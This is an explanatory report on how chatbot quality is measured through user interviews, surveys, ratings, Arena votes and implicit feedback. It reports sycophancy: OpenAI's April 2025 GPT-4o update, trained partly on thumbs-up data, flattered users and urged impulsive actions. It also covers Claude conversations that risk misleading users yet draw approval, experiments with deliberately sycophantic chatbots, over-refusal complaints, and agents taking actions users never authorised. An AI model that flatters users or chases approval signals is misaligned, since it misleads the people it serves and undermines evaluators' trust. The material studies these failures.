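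The study's main finding is that wellbeing was more closely linked to how deliberately people used AI than to how much they used Claude. Deliberate use had a correlation of 0.36 with self-knowledge, whereas time spent on Claude.ai had almost no correlation with any of the four wellbeing measures. Part of this difference may come from combining survey answers with logs, because two answers from the same questionnaire tend to agree more than an answer and a log do. People rated both their deliberateness and their wellbeing, and some people give high marks to everything, which doesn't affect usage figures taken from logs. When Anthropic adjusted for this habit, the links between deliberate use and both self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, while those with capability and life satisfaction weakened.

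Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, points out other weaknesses in the study. Only 28% of the March group answered again, and Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. There was also no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, so the fall in capability may have nothing to do with AI. OpenAI had earlier combined surveys with an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, but it paired these with a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 people, run by the MIT Media Lab. Random assignment lets researchers test for cause. For example, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had some ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for 14 days and others for one day, and found that the longer break reduced loneliness.

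### A survey across competing products

Anthropic's studies can't show whether users prefer Claude to other chatbots. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports a late-2025 survey that asked the same questions about seven products. Three independent researchers with no financial ties to the companies involved ran the survey and advertised it mainly on Reddit forums about AI and productivity, and through professional networks. It drew 388 responses, but the product ratings come only from the 237 people in the second wave, who answered after the researchers had added DeepSeek and Mistral to the list of options.

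Respondents rated each product they had used on a scale from 1 to 5. The interval in the last column is roughly the range of true averages that fit the data.

| Product | People who rated it | Average satisfaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50–4.10 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60–3.97 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51–4.04 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31–3.71 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14–3.86 |
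| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72–3.92 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39–3.52 |

The largest difference in the survey was between two groups of ChatGPT users. The 100 people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT gave it an average of 4.16, while the 39 who had started with something else gave it 2.82. The researchers suggest that a first tool sets people's expectations, or that people stay with it out of habit.

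Selection could produce the same gap. People who began with ChatGPT and disliked it have had time to leave, so those who remain are the satisfied ones. People who began elsewhere may keep ChatGPT as a second choice for occasional tasks. Each person answered the survey only once, so the results can't separate these explanations from a lasting effect of the first tool people used.

Whatever the cause, this complicates the comparison between products. ChatGPT was the first tool for 72% of the people who rated it, but Claude was the first for only 29% of its raters. If ChatGPT had also been the first tool for only 29% of its raters, and each group's average stayed the same, its overall score would drop from 3.78 to about 3.21. The near-tie in the table therefore depends on which tool raters had tried first, though this doesn't prove that Claude is better.

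The survey also asked people to name the most frustrating limitation of AI chatbots. Of 170 answers, 22.4% were about hallucination (invented facts or citations) and 15.3% were about content filters, such as refusals and blocked creative writing. Forgetting earlier instructions came next, at 10%, and 7.6% complained of wordiness, as some of CLUE's users had. Five people (2.9%) mentioned sycophancy. Anthropic's figure is higher, at 10.8%, but its interviewees could raise several concerns, whereas this question asked for the single worst one. All five complaints seem to have been about Claude, but five is too few to show a difference between products.

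The researchers argue that hallucination and filtering are a direct trade-off, because a more cautious model invents less but refuses more. That may be true of some questions, such as medical ones, but it seems less plausible for others. For example, a model could stop making up citations without becoming more reluctant to write a violent scene in a novel. The survey measured complaints, not how models behave under different settings, so we can't use it to judge how strong the trade-off is.

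### Why "statistically indistinguishable" does not mean equal

*Beyond Benchmarks* calls the satisfaction ratings of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek "statistically indistinguishable", meaning a test found no convincing evidence of a difference. This can happen because the products are equally satisfying or because too few people answered.

The difference in satisfaction between Claude's and ChatGPT's users is 0.02 points. Its standard error, calculated from the standard deviations of 1.01 and 1.10 and the numbers of raters, is √(1.01²/45 + 1.10²/139), or about 0.18. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −0.33 to 0.37, so either product's users could be about a third of a point more satisfied than the other's. That is a large range, because the top six products span only half a point.

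The researchers also compared all 21 pairs of products, using a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. At that threshold, a survey with this many Claude and ChatGPT users would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 points. Llama scored 0.83 points below ChatGPT, but the tests were so insensitive that even this difference did not reach the threshold, and by the same standard those two products would also be "indistinguishable".

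Before claiming that two products are equal, a researcher has to decide what difference is too small to matter. If the limit is 0.2 points, the whole interval for the difference has to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. With ratings as spread out as these, that would take more than 200 raters for each product. The researchers could get more from their data by looking only at people who rated both products and comparing each person's two scores. This would remove some of the differences between generous and strict raters, which the calculation above treats as noise.

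### Who answers

In the cross-platform survey, 79.5% of respondents used AI chatbots daily or almost daily. That matters because daily users of ChatGPT gave it an average of 3.89, compared with 3.28 from the rest. If half of ChatGPT's raters had been daily users instead of 82%, its average would have been about 3.6. Most respondents were in North America or South Asia, and half were developers or students.

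Anthropic's pop-up reached a much wider public, but only people who were still using Claude. Kirchner notes in *AI Use* that interviewing only users creates a bias towards seeing more advantages than disadvantages, though these people at least know the technology first-hand. Participants also had to be willing to spend 10 to 15 minutes telling an AI company what they think. In Anthropic's survey of Americans in general, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. People who distrust these companies may be more likely to close the pop-up, and they may also have more complaints.

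Researchers can partly check for this self-selection. The wellbeing study had usage data for its participants, and a company could compare such data with data on people who ignored an invitation. If those who answered used Claude twice as often, researchers could give more weight to the light users among them. This corrects only for differences that appear in the logs. Two people who use Claude equally often may still differ in how much they like it, and the one who likes it more may be more likely to answer.

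### When a company interviews its own users

Anthropic sells a chatbot, so it has an interest in reporting that users like it, but that doesn't make its results wrong. Its interviewees put unreliability first among their complaints about models' behaviour, then overrestriction, then sycophancy, and the independent survey found the same order. Anthropic also published the fall in people's sense of capability and the rates of sycophantic replies from its own model.

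The influence is more likely to come from the choice of questions. Anthropic asked 80,508 people what they would like from AI and only then what might go wrong. A consumer organisation might have started by asking about the last time a chatbot made a mistake, and would probably have heard about more mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges, in its account of a programme for outside researchers, that analyses published by AI companies "often answer the lab's questions". In spring 2026 it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies on Claude usage data. It also published the transcripts of the first 1,250 interviews so that anyone can check how it interpreted them, but neither step lets outsiders choose what the interviewer asks.

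Users may politely soften their criticism of Claude when Claude is the interviewer. Anthropic notes a related limitation of its first test. Participants knew that an AI was asking them about AI, which may have changed their answers.

Users may also hold back because of who can read their answers. For sessions completed since 23 March 2026, Anthropic's privacy page allows the company to combine what people say with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and to analyse a person's answers across several studies. Staff with a need to know can read the responses. The wellbeing study was informative because it linked answers to usage, but people who talk to Claude about their marriage may be less frank if they know about the link.

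Anthropic told the people it invited in December 2025 that it would use their answers to improve its models and services. According to its *Societal Impacts* page, the team that runs the interviews turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour and new evaluations. Users benefit if the company fixes what they complain about, but this also gives them a reason to use the interview to request changes and to stress the faults they most want fixed, whether or not those are the most serious.

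It also makes later interviews less useful as a test. Suppose Anthropic responded to the complaints about overrestriction by making Claude refuse less, and the share of users who complained then fell from 11.7% to 6%. Users would have noticed that the unnecessary refusals had gone. But they would be much less likely to report that Claude had also begun answering some requests it should have refused, because the person who gets such an answer usually wanted it. Anthropic would need to test Claude separately on prompts a model ought to refuse to find out whether the change had made it better or only more agreeable.

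## Ratings, votes and reactions recorded in chat products

An interview takes a user about ten minutes. A star rating or a vote between two answers takes a few seconds, and a complaint typed into the chat takes no extra time because the user would have written it anyway. Companies can therefore collect far more of these signals than interviews, but each one gives less detail.

### Ratings from 6% of customers

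In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) studied 8,880 contacts between a large consumer-goods company and its customers over 30 days. Some customers typed to an automated chat assistant and others spoke to a human agent by phone. Customers rated only 537 of these contacts, about 6%.

Suppose 80% of the raters (an invented figure), or about 430 people, were satisfied. If none of the other 8,343 customers were satisfied, the satisfied share of all customers would be 430/8,880, or about 5%. If all of them were, it would be 8,773/8,880, or about 99%. Without further assumptions, the ratings do not narrow that range.

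In general, if a share r of users give a rating and a share s of those are satisfied, satisfaction among all users lies between rs and rs + (1 − r). These bounds are 1 − r apart, which here is 94 percentage points. Having ten times as many customers would not narrow the gap if the share giving a rating stayed at 6%. The usual standard error of the 80%, √(0.8 × 0.2/537), or 1.7 percentage points, covers only chance variation among people who rate, so it makes the 80% look more precise than it is as an estimate for all users.

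An evaluator can narrow the bounds by assuming something about the customers who didn't rate. If their satisfaction is within 20 points of the raters', the overall share satisfied is between 61% and 99%. To defend such an assumption, the company needs evidence from customers who didn't rate, and it could contact 200 of them at random. If all 200 replied and 60% were satisfied, the estimate for all customers would be 61%, with a standard error of about 3 points. If only 100 replied, again with 60% satisfied, the other 100 could have any opinion, so the overall share could be anywhere from 33% to 80%, before accounting for sampling error.

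### Filling in the missing ratings with a model

As another solution, Hong and Potteiger had GPT-4.1 read every transcript and estimate the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5, without seeing the customer's own rating. Both work for Dimension Labs, whose software they used for the analysis, so they have an interest in the method working.

Customers' ratings and the model's inferred scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 across the 385 chats that had both. The two differed by at least two points in 83 chats, and the researchers read all 83 transcripts. In 23 of them, the model had given a high score to a polished conversation in which the customer didn't get what they came for. One customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack, and the assistant kept offering general guidance. The model inferred a 4, but the customer gave a 1. In another 29, the model gave a low score because the problem was unresolved,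 but the customer was content with how the assistant had handled it. One customer who asked to speak to a human gave a 5, while the model inferred a 2.

Some ratings were misleading. One customer who had called the assistant "very helpful" gave it a 1 and explained that they just wanted to press something. An interviewer would have found this out, but a developer who sees only the number would count this customer as unhappy.

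When the researchers excluded all the badly mismatched cases, the correlation rose to 0.914. Removing a model's worst errors always improves its results, and they acknowledge that this doesn't validate the method, so 0.65 is the figure to rely on.

They then used the model to score the contacts without ratings. The average inferred score was 3.62 for contacts that customers had rated and 2.91 for the rest. Hong and Potteiger conclude that people who answer surveys are more satisfied than people who don't. They may well be right, but the size of the gap is uncertain because nobody could check the model's scores for customers who gave no rating. The model tended to score unresolved contacts lower than customers did, so it would exaggerate the gap if unrated contacts were more often unresolved. The two groups may also differ in more than their willingness to answer, because at least 432 of the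 537 ratings came from the chat assistant, whereas the unrated contacts included phone calls.

The study also aimed to measure the parts of satisfaction separately. GPT-4.1 scored the agent's handling, the outcome, the product and the customer's effort, as well as overall satisfaction. It was told to judge the agent independently of the product, and the outcome independently of the agent's manner. The scores were still hardly distinct, and the overall score had a correlation of 0.94 with the outcome score, 0.85 with the handling score and −0.84 with the effort score. On the 284 chats with every score, the overall score alone had a correlation of 0.67 with customers' ratings, and adding the other four lowered it to 0.65.

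The correlations may arise because contacts that go well in one respect tend to go well in the others, or because a model that fills in all the scores at once keeps them consistent. The researchers say that their design can't fully separate these explanations. They could test the second by having the model score each part in a separate run and checking whether the correlations fall.

The model's scores for the agent and the product sometimes differed in a sensible way. When a customer reported that a recent purchase had made their pet very sick, for example, the model gave the agent a 5 and the product a 1. But only 4.8% of contacts had a high score for the agent and a low one for the product. For the other contacts, a company that wants to know whether customers were pleased with the assistant or just with the refund would do better to ask them.

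### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, runs the best-known ranking of language models based on pairwise votes. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site then reveals the names, and votes cast after that don't count. Hiding the names, as CLUE also did, keeps a company's reputation from influencing the votes.

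Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It assumes that each model has a positive strength p and that the probability of model A beating model B is

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

The published score S is a logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In terms of scores, the formula becomes

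P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which presents the company's open-source ranking code, includes sample scores of 1,079.39 for OpenAI's o3 and 1,061.26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference is 18.13 points, so the probability that a voter prefers o3 is 1/(1 + 10^(−18.13/400)), or about 53%, which is closer to even than the ranks alone might suggest. With a lead of 100 points, a model would win about 64% of votes.

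A program finds the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable. Two models that were never paired can still be compared through opponents they share. The Elo system used in chess is similar but updates players' scores after every game. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that scores updated this way never settle on the true values, whereas scores fitted to all the votes at once do, if true values exist.

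Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes and its score is stable. If a model wins about half of 1,000 votes, its win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 points of score. An 18-point lead between two such models would be only 1.2 times its standard error. Arena therefore publishes a rank spread next to each model's rank, showing the best and worst ranks the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores.

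A vote records which answer the user preferred, but not why or whether it was correct, and collecting more votes doesn't add that information. If both answers recommend a museum that is closed, the one the user prefers still wins. A model's overall score also depends on the mix of prompts, so a model that is strong at programming and weak at poetry will rise when more programmers visit. Arena reduces this problem with separate rankings for different subjects.

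### Corrections for style, position and maker

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. To correct for this, LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced style control, which adds each answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items to the Bradley-Terry calculation. The log-odds of model A beating model B then depend on the difference in their strength plus each difference in style multiplied by a weight estimated from the votes.

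Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are always twice as long. If answers twice as long also win 60% of votes between otherwise equal models, length explains A's whole lead, and the two models have equal scores after correcting for length.

The calculation treats padding and useful detail alike, so a model also loses credit when its answers are longer because they contain more of what users need. The four features don't cover tone, so an answer can still gain from flattering the user or stating a falsehood confidently. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company returned to the uncorrected method for its ranking of models with web search, after noticing that style had different effects there.

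In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and it has counted the votes from these battles since May. The battles are closer to normal use because the user already has a conversation under way. But Arena found two new distortions in the votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores. It also discards some votes, including about 10% as repeats of very common prompts and just under 4% because the user had tried to make a model reveal its name.

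Surge AI, a company that sells data for training and evaluating models, argues that voters favour answers that look competent over correct ones. Its staff disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes they reviewed. In one example, voters preferred an answer with an invented detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. The example is convincing, but the 52% is hard to interpret. Voters choosing between two answers at random would agree with Surge AI about half the time, so the figure implies that votes contain no information about quality as the company judges it. Surge AI also has a commercial reason to argue that unpaid voters are poor judges.

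### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) accuses Arena of favouring a few large companies. According to Cohere, which makes language models itself, the study analysed 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Its main claim is that some companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model on Arena, publish the best and withdraw the others. In the most extreme case it reports, one provider tested 27 private variants. The study also argues that big companies received far more data from the site, which helped them tune their models to its voters' preferences.

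Private testing could raise a score in two ways, which need different remedies. The first is luck. If a company tests 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, the highest score will be about 22 points too high on average, because chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 11 points. New votes after the release would correct this.

Variants also differ in how much Arena's voters actually like them. A company that picks the variant with the most appealing manner keeps the advantage however many new votes arrive. The score then correctly measures those voters' preferences, but it may be a poor guide for anyone with different needs. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which puzzled users because they didn't find it that good. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version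 on Arena may have differed slightly from the one users had and was "optimized for conversationality".

Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison, who writes a blog about language models, found this disappointing because a company can still submit dozens of variants and release whichever scores highest, without the public ever seeing the other scores. The Decoder reports that Arena also rejected the claim that submitting several variants automatically gives an advantage, and said it tries to meet every company's requests for testing.

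LMArena had a stronger case about some of the numbers, though its corrections don't answer the objection about selection. It states in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, and that the study's figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. It also states that the figures behind a claimed boost of more than 100 points from private testing were unrelated to Chatbot Arena.

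The rules have since become stricter in some respects. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This corrects for luck in the earlier votes, at least if those votes are then dropped from the calculation, which the policy does not specify. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also requires a company that wants a score published before release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. That would prevent a repeat of the confusion over Maverick. But companies can still test several variants privately, and Arena still shares conversations from those tests with them. New models are therefore likely to be partly selected for their appeal to Arena's voters.

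### Complaints, corrections and thanks

Users often give implicit feedback in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts this feedback into five categories from earlier research. The user may praise the answer, rephrase the request, point out that something is wrong, point it out and explain how to fix it, or ask for something the answer left out. The last four count as negative, so "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" is negative feedback even though the user may be happy with the rest of the plot.

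Early work relied on cruder signs of quality. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages that people had written to Meta's BlenderBot. In one version, they treated any reply as a sign that the chatbot's last message was good. They trained a classifier to predict replies and had the chatbot send whichever of 20 candidate messages scored highest. The share of the chatbot's messages that were controversial rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share that were unfriendly rose from 9% to 12.5%, perhaps because provoked users write back. Human judges liked the messages no better than before. When they instead counted only joyful replies of at least five words, controversial messages fell to 8.5% and judges preferred the new chatbot.

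*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for more specific signs in 148,715 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection called WildChat. GPT-4 was given a list of nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations (9.1%) and satisfaction in 5,447 (3.7%). The paper adds these to get a total of 12.8%, which counts any conversation with both kinds twice. GPT-4 agreed with human labels less well on dissatisfaction (kappa 0.50) than on satisfaction (0.69), although dissatisfaction is more useful for finding faults.

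Liu, Zhang and Choi found far more feedback in the same collection. They labelled every user message after the first in 34 WildChat conversations by hand. Of the 34 second messages, 30 contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The sample is small, but sampling error can't explain so large a difference. The main reason is probably that their definition of feedback includes requests for more detail, which are an ordinary way to continue a conversation.

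Automatic detection adds errors. On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected feedback with a precision of 61% and a recall of 36%. It missed nearly two thirds of the feedback, and its count would be about 59% of the true number.

Even a perfect detector would miss what users don't say, such as the objections in ThoughtTrace's private notes. When a user leaves without replying, the developer can't tell whether they got what they needed or gave up.

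### Useful complaints, poor training data

The content of complaints is still informative. Liu, Zhang and Choi checked whether users were mostly annoyed by refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers, and the rate did not differ meaningfully between answers that drew praise, complaints or neither. Users mainly complained about answers they found inadequate, and many wrote what was missing.

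Praise was a less reliable sign of a good answer. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read them, they found that some users praised a chatbot for not refusing an improper request, and others used praise to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewarded all praised answers would therefore reward some that the chatbot should not have given.

The researchers then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They took conversations in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write a better answer to the original request, either from scratch or after seeing the complaint. They trained small models on 20,000 such answers. As a control, they also trained models on answers written from scratch to randomly chosen requests. The table shows the results for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat conversations. GPT-4 graded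 its answers on the benchmarks MT-Bench, which has short questions people wrote for the test, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Reward praised answers, penalise criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to criticised requests | 6.38 | 28.0 |
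| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the best result on short questions and the worst on complex ones. The drop was larger for Mistral-7B, another small model, which scored 56.2 on WildBench after training on random requests and 31.8 after training with the complaints. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that the training taught models to guess at unspoken wishes, which helps when a request is vague but hurts when the user has already said exactly what they want.

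This seems plausible, because a complaint is about one person's wishes. If a user asks for a recipe and then complains that it contains nuts, the corrected recipe has no nuts, and a model trained on it without seeing the complaint learns to leave out nuts for everyone. The experiment used old, small models, and a language model did the grading, so it can't show how a current chatbot's users would react. It does show that an accurate complaint can still be poor training data for other conversations.

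### Ranking agents by their users' reactions

Arena has used reactions alongside votes since June 2026, when it launched a ranking of agents. Agents are models that carry out longer tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Arena assigns each session a model at random and records what happens, because people rarely want to watch two agents do the same hour of work to compare them. One measure is whether the user's praise outnumbers their complaints during a task, and another is how the agent responds to corrections.

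In September, Arena fixed a flaw in its measure for corrections. The measure had counted only whether a model repaired a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit, while one that made many had many chances to score. The new version covers every reply that can be judged.

A separate Arena ranking counts failures such as actions the user never authorised, and it originally relied on users objecting to them. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which republishes the company's announcements, Arena changed this in November because users overlook some failures. Models from several companies now read each sampled session in full, and a failure counts if most of them agree. Measured failure rates rose for most agents, but partly because Arena introduced a stricter definition at the same time, so the increase isn't a measure of how much users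 had missed.

### Predicting one person's satisfaction, answer by answer

If a model could predict how users would rate an answer, developers could test a new chatbot without asking anyone. Arena moved in this direction in July 2026 with AutoEvals, which rank models with the help of other models trained on millions of past votes (*Product Changelog*). Such a system predicts what voters in general would prefer.

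In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to predict individual users' ratings. Their data included 6,474 chatbot answers that 90 users rated from 1 to 5 while planning recipes, gifts, trips or ways to learn a skill. The conversations were in Chinese, and many of the users were students.

A language model predicts a person's ratings for one kind of task by first reading that person's rated conversations about the other kinds. It writes a short profile of how generously the person rates and what, for them, separates a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5. The model then uses the profile to score each new answer. Finally, a program keeps the order of the scores but changes their values so that their distribution matches the person's earlier ratings.

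The predictions had a correlation of 0.36 with the real ratings, so they accounted for about 13% of the variation. The best method without personal information reached 0.21, but reusing a score that the same person had given to a similar earlier answer reached 0.33. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from knowing how someone tends to rate, rather than from predicting their opinion of the particular answer.

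The profile helped more with finding dissatisfied users. Wang and colleagues measure this with F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 rose from 0.24 with reused scores to 0.37 with the profile. A model would have an F1 of 0.37 if, for example, it flagged 37% of the answers people disliked and 37% of its flags were correct. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, the correlation and F1 were both 0.42 on a subset of 20 users.

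GPT-4.1 achieved a higher correlation, 0.65, in the customer-service study, but its task was easier. It was given whole conversations, including the customer's thanks or complaints, whereas this evaluator gets only the conversation up to the answer and must predict the reaction.

Wang and colleagues used their evaluator to build a benchmark, PersTurnBench. At each of 300 points in the recorded conversations, a new chatbot writes the next answer and the evaluator predicts how the original user would have rated it. None of the 90 people saw these new answers. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averaging over 300 answers removes much of the random error in the predictions, but if the evaluator rates a style of answer higher than people do, every chatbot with that style will score too high. The researchers recommend using the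 benchmark to narrow down candidates before a study with real users.

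## When users approve of answers that serve them badly

Ratings and votes measure approval, meaning how much a user liked an answer. Evaluators also want to know about benefit, meaning whether the answer left the user better informed or helped them make a good decision. The two usually go together, because people like answers that solve their problems. But users can approve of an answer that doesn't benefit them when they don't know about a fault, as with the closed museum, or when the fault is pleasant. Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, which is pleasant because people enjoy agreement.

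### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened at each step.

The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The resulting behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

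For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

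An invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings give the honest answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.66. If they make up 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.74, even though users' ratings haven't changed.

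OpenAI then tested the new version with offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of prompts without any users, and the results generally looked good. Next, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. But one measure in OpenAI's A/B tests is the share of thumbs up, which the new version had been trained to earn. A good result on that measure showed that the training had worked, but was weak evidence that the answers were better for users.

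OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and none of the checks a model had to pass before release tested for it. OpenAI weighed the staff's concerns against good results, and launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

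The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

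User feedback therefore helped to cause the fault and later to reveal it. OpenAI doesn't explain why users reacted favourably before the launch and less so afterwards. Far more people were using the model by then, and many may have described in words what they couldn't express with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users may also have tired of the flattery after several chats.

OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It concluded that user feedback is critical but that the company is responsible for interpreting it correctly, and that it should distrust favourable metrics when they conflict with what testers notice. It promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. This is the company's account of its own mistake, and because the update combined several changes, the account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy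 came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

### Ratings of conversations that could mislead people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use of Claude, using 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm that someone's partner is manipulative after hearing only one side, or write a breakup message that the user sends unchanged. The researchers measured only the potential because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

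Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from "none" to "severe". Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to 563,612 others that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential, for all three types (beliefs, values and actions). The paper charts these differences but doesn't list the figures for them.

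The pattern changed where users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. The share of thumbs up was well below the baseline in conversations with signs that the user had taken a step or adopted a value judgement that wasn't truly theirs, but still above it in those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. People who regretted sending a message knew something had gone wrong, whereas people who had come to believe in a conspiracy usually didn't.

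Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised unwanted actions partly by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who write that are likely to give a thumbs down. They recognised false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", whose writers are likely to give a thumbs up. Such cases were also rare. In the sample of 1.5 million conversations, about 720 (0.048%) were graded as showing signs of adopted false beliefs and about 270 (0.018%) as showing signs of unwanted actions. None in that sample were graded as showing adopted value judgements, so the low ratings for that type may rest on very few conversations.

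The comparison with the baseline has weaknesses too. Only some users rate their conversations, and Anthropic, which published a summary of the study, expects them to choose to rate notably good or bad ones. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so the user may have liked it for reasons unrelated to the risky part. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer.

Timing could also explain some of the gap. The share of thumbs up among all rated conversations rose from about 74% in the last three months of 2024 to about 83% between June and October 2025. Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, and the published comparison pools all the months. If all these conversations dated from June to October 2025, and users rated them like any others from those months, their share of thumbs up would be about 3 percentage points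 above the overall baseline.

Some of these conversations may not have served people badly. In one test case that Claude generated for the study, a user who is tired, hungry and behind on a report asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to stop and eat, take ten minutes, and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The grading counts the first answer as disempowering, though many people in that position would reasonably prefer it and might be better off with it. Anthropic points out that users mostly asked for this kind of direction themselves. Their approval shows that they got what they asked for, which is sometimes good for them.

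The researchers used 360 such test cases to examine a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people will prefer and then supplies a reward signal in training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each prompt and let the preference model choose among them. When it had more answers to choose from, the share of disempowering ones it chose changed little, so it neither favoured them nor filtered them out. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may be why it didn't share the bias in the users' raw ratings.

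### Experiments with agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 Americans were randomly assigned to sycophantic or critical answers. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum.

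In the third experiment of a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The first, sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

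The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed participants' average answers on scales of about seven points. The first results column comes from one of the two experiments with imagined disputes.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
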